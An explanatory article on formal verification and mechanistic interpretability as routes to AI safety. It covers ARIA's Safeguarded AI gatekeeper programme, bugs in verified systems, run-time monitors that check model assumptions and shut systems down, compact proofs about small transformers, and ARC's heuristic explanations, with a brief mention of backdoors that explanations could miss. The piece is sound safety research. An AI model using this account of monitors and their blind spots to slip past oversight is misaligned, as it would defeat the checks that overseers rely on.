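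The size of the gap between the model and the deployed system depends on the claim. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that, as he describes it, would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, also mention the narrower goal of a machine that provably cannot synthesise certain pathogens.

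If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, that proof needs only a model of the machine, but proving that everything else is harmless needs a model of human biology. The narrower theorem seems achievable and would be useful. It would show that the machine refused a particular order because the sequence was on the list, but not why the sequence is dangerous, and it would not cover a new, unlisted pathogen.

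### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into developing these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first directed, originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

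In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, redirects the money in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), to open-source tools that help people and AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. She judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and focuses instead on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

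The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA announces eight such projects on its *Safeguarded AI* page, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes. In an open call on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions. A separate team then attacks each system to look for weaknesses.

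ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and does not cite the difficulty of modelling the world. The new focus does make modelling easier, though, because a specification for a security program refers mostly to data and other programs. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. She expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will most need to understand and examine those.

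### Where verified software failed

Earlier research shows where attackers might look. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. None involves AI. Each coordinates several servers that hold copies of the same data. Each also has a machine-checked proof, but the researchers found 16 bugs.

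| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified program to the network and operating system | 11 | A server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Specifications and tests | 2 | The specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once |
| Protocols, the rules by which servers coordinate | 0 | None found |

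The proofs worked as intended. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs in three verified prototypes and found none, although protocols are hard to get right and mature unverified systems had many such bugs. The bugs they did find were mostly in the small amount of code that connected the verified parts to everything else. Three prototypes are a small sample, so other systems may have a different mix of bugs.

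Some of the failures were easy to connect with the proofs. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates in a way that let the network lose or duplicate them. As a result, a user could see a reply without seeing the message it answered. An engineer who compared the algorithm's assumptions with the actual network would have found the fault.

In other cases the proof left out the relevant assumption. A function generated automatically from Verdi's verified code ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not account for memory limits, so an engineer could have studied it closely without learning what would cause the crash.

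IronFleet's servers discarded duplicate requests, but its specification did not require them to. In a payment system, for example, carrying out a request twice could charge a customer twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled duplicate detection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered system still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this feature. Anyone who relied on the proof to explain how IronFleet worked would have missed a feature that many users need.

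### When leaving things out helps

Scientists often simplify in order to explain, though these cases make abstraction look like a regrettable compromise. The ideal gas model, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, although real molecules have a size and do attract one another. The model still explains why halving a gas's volume at a constant temperature doubles its pressure. The same molecules now hit each part of the walls twice as often. A calculation that tracked every molecule might predict the pressure more accurately, but it would make this reason harder to see. The simple model becomes inaccurate at high pressure, where the molecules are so crowded that their size and attraction matter.

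An idealisation like this one leaves out features of the real system, whereas an over-approximation allows everything the real system can do and more. If an over-approximation is safe, the real system is therefore safe too, but the same does not hold in general for an idealisation. A model of a bridge that leaves out the wind may explain how the bridge carries traffic, but it cannot prove that the bridge will survive a storm. An over-approximation can prove safety without explaining the system's behaviour, as the two-neuron network showed.

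Some models are both safe and explanatory. Mitsch describes a robot that has to avoid other moving agents. Its model bounds how far each agent could get in a limited time, without predicting where the agent will go. Suppose the robot can stop within 1.5 seconds and people nearby walk at no more than 2 metres per second. Anyone more than 3 metres from every part of the robot's stopping path cannot reach that path before the robot stops. The model over-approximates people's behaviour by allowing for every direction they could walk in, though each person takes only one. It also explains well why the robot is safe, because the direction people choose does not affect the result.

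Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same technique for AI systems that deal with people. An accurate model of human behaviour would probably be too complicated to understand, but a model can instead specify a set of things people might do, and the proof must then cover all of them. This works best when the set is easy to describe. Listing everything a person might do after reading a chatbot's advice is much harder than drawing a circle around the places a pedestrian could reach.

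The robot example also suggests that an abstract model explains a behaviour when the details it leaves out make no difference to that behaviour. The direction in which people walk makes no difference to the robot's safety, so a model that explains the safety can leave it out. The link between the two neurons makes no difference to whether y is greater than −1.5, but it does affect the levelling off at 1, so a model without the link can explain only the first.

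Mitsch gives further reasons to treat formal models as explanations. A model can divide a system into components and state what each assumes about the others and guarantees in return. After an accident, investigators can ask which assumption failed and which component was responsible for it. Engineers can also write a series of models, from a simple outline to a detailed design, and prove that each preserves the safety of the one before. A newcomer can then start with the outline and move to the more detailed models as needed. A list of assumptions is often more useful to safety-case reviewers than the proof itself, provided they remember that the list may be incomplete, as Verdi's was when it left out the memory limit.

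### Checking the model while the system runs

Engineers can also test a model's assumptions continuously after deployment. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) assume in *ModelPlex* that any model of a physical system will deviate from reality. Their method derives a run-time monitor from the verified model, with a proof that the monitor checks the right conditions. The safety proof applies to the real system as long as its behaviour fits the model, and the monitor detects when it no longer does.

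For example, a controller might fill a tank that can hold 100 litres. The model assumes that water flows in at no more than 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The controller checks the level every 10 seconds and opens the valve only if the tank contains 80 litres or less. At most 20 litres can enter before the next check, so the tank never overflows.

The monitor compares each reading with the one before and raises an alarm if the level has risen by more than 20 litres. Suppose the water pressure increases and 23 litres enter in 10 seconds. If the tank held 50 litres, it now holds 73 and the controller can close the valve in time, but if it held 80, it has already overflowed by the time the alarm sounds. Detecting that a model no longer fits ensures safety only if the design leaves enough margin to respond.

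The alarm is also a partial explanation. The engineer learns from it that the assumed limit on the inflow, which the tank's safety depended on, no longer holds, but not whether the pressure rose, someone fitted a wider pipe or the sensor is faulty.

Mitsch notes that when sensors are imperfect, a monitor has to check whether any run of the model could have produced their readings. If each tank reading may be off by 1 litre, an apparent rise of 22 litres could be a real rise of 20, so the monitor should not raise an alarm until the apparent rise exceeds 22. Some real violations will therefore go unnoticed, and the controller needs extra room in the tank to allow for them.

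Mitsch suggests that engineers can also use records from monitors to find out which parts of a model a set of tests has covered, whether a simulator resembles the real environment in the respects that matter for safety, and whether a machine's safety margin is shrinking as it ages. Engineers could not answer these questions about the deployed system from the original proof.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) combines monitors with a proof that covers the controller's executable program as well as its model. The researchers used three theorem provers and tried the result on robot hardware. The main remaining assumption behind the robot's safety is that the model of its physical environment is accurate, and the monitors check this as the robot moves.

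Dalrymple and colleagues propose switching an AI system off when a monitor finds signs that the world model is inaccurate. Switching off can be dangerous, for example when a car is moving, so they recommend a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their self-driving example, the backup has its own, more limited specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. They also suggest approving an AI system only for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. A shorter period also makes the proof easier, because the world model does not have to predict as far ahead.

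A monitor that never raises an alarm is good evidence that the safety proof applies, but not necessarily that the model explains the system. For example, a monitor based on the interval model of the two-neuron network would check that y stays between −1 and 2. In exact arithmetic y always stays between 0 and 1, so the monitor would never raise an alarm, and an engineer would learn nothing from it about why the output levels off.

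## Does a shorter proof show more understanding of the system?

The interval proof about the two-neuron network was short because it ignored how the neurons worked together, and it could support only a weak claim. A proof can also be short because its author knows how the network works and can skip most of the checking. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that compact proofs, which take much less computation to check than trying every input, both require and provide understanding of the mechanism. If so, researchers could grade an explanation of a network by turning it into a proof and seeing how long the proof is and how much it establishes.

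### The largest of four numbers

The test case is a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the inputs. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time. They chose lists of four because testing a model on every possible input would have been impractical for longer lists.

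Each model has a single layer and gives its answer at the last position in the list. Three calculations contribute to it:

- Attention decides how much weight each of the four numbers gets.
- A copying step adds to the scores of the 64 possible answers, in proportion to those weights.
- A direct path carries the last number straight to the output, bypassing attention.

The researchers used standard interpretability methods to work out what one model does, then confirmed it on the rest. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by 1, and hardly depends on the last number or the order of the list. The model exponentiates these scores to get weights, so 50 gets about 3.4 times the weight of 49 and about 41 times the weight of 47. The copying step then mostly raises the output score of whichever number received the weight, and the direct path adds very little.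 Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

### How each fact removes cases

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a model's weights and a general argument that the program never overstates any model's accuracy. A mistaken belief about the mechanism can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. The researchers estimate a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A program that always returns zero gives a valid and very short proof that establishes nothing. A brute-force program runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs and gets the exact accuracy.

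Between these extremes, facts about the model let the program skip cases. Attention takes a weighted average of what the numbers contribute, and an average can't be worse than the worst value in it. So instead of running the list 12, 31, 50, 20, the program can check lists that contain 50, end in 20 and otherwise use only 12 or only 31. If the model gets all of those right, it gets the original right too. Because order hardly matters, the program can also assume the least favourable order instead of trying each one. This leaves about 87,000 combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other. The program also calculates the tables for the three paths once and reuses them. This is called the cubic proof because the number of combinations grows with the cube of how many different numbers are allowed.

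The sub-cubic proof also uses the fact that smaller numbers get less attention. If the largest number is 50, the program might treat everything from 0 to 46 as one case and assume that each of these numbers does as much harm as the worst of them could. If it can't prove this way that the model gets a list right, it counts that list as a failure.

The quadratic proof goes further. Nearly all the variation in the attention scores follows a single pattern, in which larger numbers score higher. The program uses that pattern in place of the full table of scores and bounds how much the remainder could matter.

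| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 models, and the other figures are rounded to the nearest power of two. The researchers tried 102 strategies, 100 of them variants of the sub-cubic proof. The quadratic variant in the table guarantees less than half the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof does, yet requires almost as much computation. It checks attention with less computation, but the program still has to multiply out the whole copying table, which takes most of the computation. Gross and colleagues attribute this partly to not knowing how the model copies 64 different numbers through an internal representation with only 32 dimensions.

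The savings in computation are much greater for longer lists. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Do compact proofs require and provide understanding?

The evidence that compact proofs require understanding comes from the last column of the table. Unexplained dimensions are the numbers that a proof has to look up in the model because its assumptions don't determine them. Brute force treats the model as a black box that assigns 64 scores to each of 64⁴ inputs, so it has 64⁵ = 2³⁰ unknown numbers. The cubic proof needs only the tables for the separate paths. Three of these have 64 × 64 entries and two have 64 × 4, which totals 12,800, or about 2¹⁴. Across the strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be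 shorter.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program with fewer numbers to look up will usually do less arithmetic. The measure can also miss useful knowledge. One version of the sub-cubic proof leaves out a trick that relies on some parts of the calculation varying little. It has the same number of operations and unexplained dimensions as the version with the trick, to the nearest power of two, but proves an accuracy of only 0.349 instead of 0.702.

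A comparison between models is more convincing, because a more faithful description gave a better guarantee even when the proofs were equally long. Some of the proofs treat attention as if it followed the size pattern exactly, which is closer to the truth for some models than for others. On average, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one. For one group of proofs, the fitted line puts the proved share of a model's true accuracy at about 0.54 when the ratio between the two strengths is 500, and 0.59 when it is 750. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between models.

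The relationship reverses across strategies, and proofs that use more understanding give worse guarantees. Gross and colleagues recognise this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. More understanding lets a proof compress the model further, and compression usually loses information.

There is less evidence that compact proofs provide understanding. In one case, the researchers replaced the direct path's contribution for each last number with its average over all last numbers. The guarantee barely changed, which showed that this path hardly depends on the last number. But they acknowledge that their proofs led to no "qualitatively novel insights". They had learned the main mechanism from interpretability methods before they wrote any of the proofs.

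### How small errors become useless bounds

In the model the researchers studied most closely, the remainder left after removing the main attention patterns is small. Its entries differ by less than 1.85 within any row of the table. Increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the remainder almost never changes which number gets the most attention. The program has to establish this without multiplying together the four matrices that produce the remainder, because the shorter proof is meant to avoid that multiplication.

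A product of matrices can stretch a vector by at most the product of the individual matrices' largest stretches, which here are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. This standard inequality gives a limit of 43 on the spread within a row. A method that needs even less computation uses the square root of the sum of each matrix's squared entries, and gives a limit of 2,732.

| How the program limits the remainder | Limit on the spread | Difference in size needed to guarantee more attention |
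|---|---|---|
| Looks at the actual entries | 1.85 | 1 |
| Multiplies the matrices, then limits the stretch | 10.7 | 2 |
| Limits each matrix's stretch separately | 43 | 7 |
| Applies the researchers' own inequality, matrix by matrix | 97 | 14 |
| Uses the sums of squares | 2,732 | None is enough |

The last column shows each limit divided by 7 and rounded up. The quadratic proof relies on the researchers' own inequality, so it can only prove that 50 gets more attention than numbers that are 36 or less. This largely explains why it proves so little.

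The inequalities allow for the case where each matrix's output points exactly in the direction the next matrix stretches most. These matrices look like noise, so their directions don't line up, but nobody has a short proof of that.

If the errors were related in a known way, the program could use the relationship. Suppose one part of a calculation adds 10 in case A and subtracts 10 in case B, while another part does the reverse. The total is always zero, but a program that takes the worst value of each part separately gets −20. If the program is told that both parts depend on the same case, it can get zero. Noise has no such relationship to use. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up.

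### Grading rival explanations

Proofs of this kind have helped settle a disagreement about how another network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi later cited this network as having two inconsistent explanations. It combines permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, which make 14,400 ordered pairs. For each pair, the network must output the permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

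In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them, but they did not explain how its neurons carry out the multiplication. The following year, Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed that each neuron deals with a family of permutations, such as all those that move object 2 to place 4. When the right answer lies outside the neuron's family, the neuron raises the scores of all the answers outside that family.

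Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The network stores a symmetrical set of points. Every permutation rearranges these points among themselves, much as turning a tetrahedron can make its corners change places. For five objects, the simplest set has five points in four-dimensional space, and the network needs at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. Together these neurons give each possible answer a score that depends only on how it differs from the right answer.

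To test an explanation, a program does the following:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealised network.
3. For each input, it limits how much the real network's scores could reduce that margin.
4. It counts the inputs on which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

If the margin is 5 and the real scores could reduce it by at most 3, the real network still gives the right answer. If they could reduce it by 6, the proof counts the input as a failure, although the real network may get it right. Under the explanation based on symmetrical points, the margin is the same for every input, so the program only has to run the idealised network once.

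Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 trained networks. The explanation based on families gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. Their own explanation gave at least 95% for 45 networks and close to 0% for roughly half. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. When they inspected the networks with poor guarantees, they found that many did not fit the explanation. Some, for instance, lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, so the poor guarantees had exposed real gaps in the researchers' understanding.

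A guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence that an explanation is wrong. The explanation based on families correctly describes a pattern in the neurons, but it leaves many of the weights undetermined, so the proof has to use worst-case assumptions about them. Wu and colleagues also concede that they may have made harsher assumptions than necessary when they turned the explanation into a proof. A good guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation. The more usual method of altering parts of the network and observing the effect seems to give weaker evidence. When the researchers repeated Stander's experiments on a network that the families explanation could not fit, the results still supported that explanation.

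The new explanation also showed why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of the permutations much more often than another four-dimensional one, a puzzle from Chughtai's work. The answer came from studying the points, not from the speed of the proof. The more common representation needs a set of at least 5 points, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

### Writing the proofs automatically

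People wrote all of these proofs by hand, which limits the method to small networks and simple tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how, in principle, a program could produce a proof for any model that has a crosscoder. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but one set of features describes the activations of many layers at once. The proof works through the model layer by layer, with

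error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. Suppose K is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.1. After ten layers the limit on the error is 0.1 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 102, even if the actual error stays small throughout. For the language models in the paper, the guarantees for a whole model are indeed vacuous, although those within a single layer are not.

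Part of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron and so cannot be treated separately. The researchers used this part of the error to measure how strongly features interact, then trained crosscoders to keep that measure low. In a model with 33 million parameters, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the full set's performance with a crosscoder trained this way, compared with 10% with an ordinary crosscoder. The proof failed for the whole model, but it showed where the list of features fell short as an explanation.

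### ARC's alternative to proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the largest-of-four study, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from it. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC welcomed the finding that shorter proofs can explain more but argued that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof must allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Proving that something has no structure is also very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nearly everyone expects it.

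ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. These are best estimates based on the assumption that parts of a model are unrelated unless someone points out a connection. Suppose a neuron that detects curves feeds a neuron in a later layer that also detects curves. To prove what the later neuron will do, you would have to rule out any other neuron that cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers normally assume there is no such neuron until somebody finds one, and heuristic explanations are based on the same assumption. For the largest-of-four models, ARC roughly followed the cubic proof but estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst. The result was much closer to the models' true accuracy than any of the compact proofs' guarantees.

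However, the conclusion may be wrong if the model contains structure that nobody has pointed out, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. ARC hopes to deal with this by building the explanation while the model trains and recording new structure as it appears.

### Surprise accounting

The largest-of-four study scores a proof on two scales, length and proved accuracy, and has no rule for trading one against the other. ARC measures both the cost of an explanation and what it leaves unexplained in bits, so that they can be added:

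total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

One bit is the amount of surprise in a fair coin landing heads. ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit has seven AND or OR gates and receives all eight inputs, and a final gate combines the two halves' outputs. NOT gates, which reverse a value, appear at various points. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

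With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits.

We first notice that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could equally well have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE three times out of four on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits, and the total is 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Gate inputs in one half correspond to gate inputs in the other, which gives 15 pairs, counting the two inputs to the final gate as one pair. In the eight first-layer pairs, exactly one input has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both do or neither does. These 15 coincidences add 15 bits.

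The first gates in each half therefore receive opposite inputs, a correlation of −1. Two corresponding gates still give opposite outputs if they are of different kinds, but their outputs agree half the time if they are of the same kind. Someone who hasn't looked at the kinds of gate should expect the correlation to halve at each layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125 at the last gate. That raises the chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and the total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.

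Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR. These seven coincidences add 7 bits of surprise. De Morgan's laws state, for example, that "not (A and B)" means the same as "not A or not B". They imply that one half of the circuit is always the opposite of the other. One of them must therefore be true, so the output is always TRUE and adds no further surprise.

| What the explanation points out | Cost in bits | Chance of TRUE | Remaining surprise | Total |
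|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

The complete explanation is also a proof, though ARC doesn't expect this in general. One sentence is enough to say that one half of the circuit is the opposite of the other. The 23 bits measure how many coincidences that sentence accounts for, not its length.

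The pattern of NOT gates took 15 bits to describe and reduced the remaining surprise by only slightly more than that. On its own it would have seemed nearly worthless, but the full explanation depends on it. The families explanation of the permutation networks may be similar. It scored 0% by itself, yet the better explanation accounts for its pattern, among other things.

### Where ARC's programme stands

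In 2025 ARC set a more specific goal. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an algorithm based on an understanding of a network's structure should be able to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing does with the same amount of computation. ARC hopes to do much better on highly structured networks.

Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to detect one, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each chance separately with about 3 million trials in all.

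An estimate counts as "mechanistic" only if it never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, we would ordinarily infer that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic algorithm can't use this pattern without a structural reason for it. ARC's Jacob Hilton discusses the underlying principle, which could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, in the talk *Low probability estimation*.

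ARC writes that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because only an algorithm has to read it. A person who wants to know why a system behaves as it does would find such an explanation no easier to use than a certificate with thousands of leaves.

Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives a mixed account of progress in 2026. One of the best results is an algorithm that estimates the average output of networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because they contain learned structure. Winer says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem about finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. ARC had also hoped to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but that work is mostly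 on hold.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the programme rests on two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

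### Understanding or computation?

The largest-of-four study measures the length of every proof by its running time. The brute-force program would take only a few lines to write, because it just tries every input. The sub-cubic program needs pages of supporting mathematics but runs about 67 million times faster. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three ways to measure an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it refers to, the length of its statement, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Running time is not one of them, and the brute-force proof might well be simpler by the last two measures.

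Running time can also fall for reasons unrelated to the network. Wu and colleagues count operations assuming that computers multiply matrices by the schoolbook method. A faster method would shorten the brute-force proof for every network without improving our understanding of any of them.

Even the drop from 2⁴⁷ operations to 2²⁵ depends heavily on general facts. The argument about weighted averages applies to every one-layer transformer of this kind, including one with random weights. The cubic program would take about as long to run on a random model, but would prove almost nothing about its accuracy. A proof's length therefore depends mainly on how much its author assumes. The guarantee shows how well those assumptions fit a particular model, so it is much better evidence of understanding than the length.

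The assumptions can also be quite shallow. Gross and colleagues note that most of their proofs only needed the fact that the model's calculations vary more in some respects than in others. Had they asked why one attention pattern dominates, they would have found that attention rises steadily with size, which is central to the mechanism. Their proofs didn't require this step, so the researchers wouldn't expect an automated search for compact proofs to discover it.

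A weak guarantee is harder to interpret. Gross and colleagues take it as a sign of gaps in what researchers understand, whereas ARC thinks some of the missing accuracy comes from interactions with no structure to discover. ARC seems right about the attention remainder. Someone who multiplies out the matrices can see that the remainder is harmless, and there may be no further reason to find. The limit is 2,732 because this is hard to prove with little computation, and knowing more about how the model picks the largest number would not make it easier.

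Compact proofs are therefore most useful for testing explanations that people have already put into words. One such explanation, which anyone can understand, is that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it. The sub-cubic proof uses this explanation and assumes the worst case for much of what the explanation leaves out, but still guarantees that the model gives the right answer on about 70% of inputs.

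## How large are the proofs, and can people read them?

Compact proofs are short because somebody has already worked out a good deal about the network. A verifier is not given that information, and its certificates are usually far too long for anyone to read.

### Why proof trees grow

If the verifier has to split n neurons into active and inactive cases before any branch ends in a contradiction, the proof tree has 2ⁿ leaves.

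This can happen even when the reason for the property is simple. Suppose a network has ten inputs, each between −1 and 1, and its output y is the sum of ten terms of the form

ReLU(x) − x/2.

Each term is half the absolute value of its input. For x = 0.6 it is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and for x = −0.6 it is 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. No term can exceed 0.5, so y can't exceed 5.

Now suppose a verifier has to prove that y is always less than 5.9. The verifier assumes only that the output of an unsplit neuron is between 0 and 1 and at least as large as the input. This allows an output of 1 from an input of −1, which would make that neuron's term 1.5. With nine neurons split and one unsplit, the upper bound on y is 9 × 0.5 + 1.5 = 6, which is too high. The verifier therefore has to split all ten neurons on every branch, which produces a tree with 1,024 leaves. For 30 inputs and the same margin, the tree would have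 more than a billion leaves.

One more inequality makes the tree unnecessary. For any x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, so ReLU(x) − x/2 is at most 1/2, and ten such terms add up to at most 5. Many verifiers use this inequality, though in deeper networks it is often too loose to eliminate all case splitting. The size of a certificate therefore depends on both the network and the facts the verifier can use.

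Better inequalities probably can't keep every proof short. When a property fails, a counterexample is short evidence. Isac and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a method of producing similarly short evidence for every property that holds would prove that NP = coNP. Whether these two classes are equal is a major open problem in complexity theory, and most researchers in the field expect them to differ. If they are right, some networks have true safety properties with no short proof in any system of rules. This limit concerns the worst cases and doesn't predict the size of the proof for any particular network.

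### Certificates in practice

In the same paper, Isac and colleagues produced certificates for 113 properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The proof trees had 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per property. The checker rejected 77 of the leaves, probably because of rounding errors in the verifier. A slower solver with exact arithmetic then confirmed, in less than 20 seconds each, that all 77 cases were contradictory. The verdicts were therefore right, but 16 of the 113 certificates contained at least one faulty leaf, which a person reading the proofs would be very unlikely to find.

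A certificate contains both leaves and lemmas, which tighten the bounds on neurons. In their 2025 paper on shrinking proofs, Isac and colleagues counted the lists of multipliers in both and found an average of 302,021 for ACAS Xu. Each list has one multiplier per equation, and a network with 300 neurons and five outputs has roughly 600 equations. That makes about 180 million numbers, many of them zeros. Reading them at one per second, without sleeping, would take nearly six years.

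Most of this material turned out to be unnecessary. The verifier stores each lemma as soon as it derives it, before it can know whether the proof will need it. The new method works backwards each time the verifier closes a leaf:

1. It rebuilds the leaf's combined equation and notes which bounds the contradiction uses.
2. If a lemma supplied one of those bounds, it marks the lemma as needed and examines that lemma's own multipliers in the same way.
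3. If the contradiction has room to spare, it tries to do without some of the lemmas.
4. Once the verifier has finished with a part of the tree, it deletes the lemmas there that nothing needs.

As an example of the third step, suppose the left side of the combined equation is at most −10. A contradiction only requires it to be below zero. Three lemmas lowered this limit by 2, 3 and 7. Removing the first two raises it to −5, which is still a contradiction. Removing the third as well would raise it to 2, so that lemma has to stay. The best-performing version of this step starts with the lemmas that depend on the most others, because dropping one of those may make several more unnecessary.

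| Benchmark | Lists before | Lists after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66 s | 8 s |
| CERSYVE, control systems | 163,592 | 51,493 | 14 s | 2.8 s |
| CORA, handwritten digits | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
| MaxLeaky, types of wine | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
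| safeNLP, sentence classification | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

On average, the certificates shrank by 37% to 82% and checking took 30% to 88% less time, while the verifier ran up to 20% longer. Tracing which lemmas the proof used, without the third step, was enough to remove 80% of an average ACAS Xu certificate. Tracing also kept the verifier within its 16 gigabytes of memory on all 180 ACAS Xu problems, instead of running out on 57 of them, and the verifier proved 107 properties instead of 82.

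Trimming helps anyone who has to run the checker, since checking an untrimmed certificate for the handwritten digits took longer on average than finding the proof. But a trimmed ACAS Xu certificate would still take about a year to read at one number a second. Trimming also leaves each surviving list unchanged. In the three-neuron network, replacing the list revealed the reason for the property. Isac and colleagues leave changes of that kind to future work.

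Certificates from other fields can be much larger. Pythagorean triples are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof of impossibility takes up nearly 200 terabytes. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate that a person who read English day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year. At that speed, reading the proof would take about 400,000 years, and the reader would still not know why the limit is 7,825 rather than some other number.

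### Limits on short explanations

Several recent theorems limit how far explanations short enough to read can replace these certificates. The theorems use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program can do much better than list them. Dowek suggests using this measure to define explanation, so that an algorithm and its input explain a statement only if together they are shorter than the statement.

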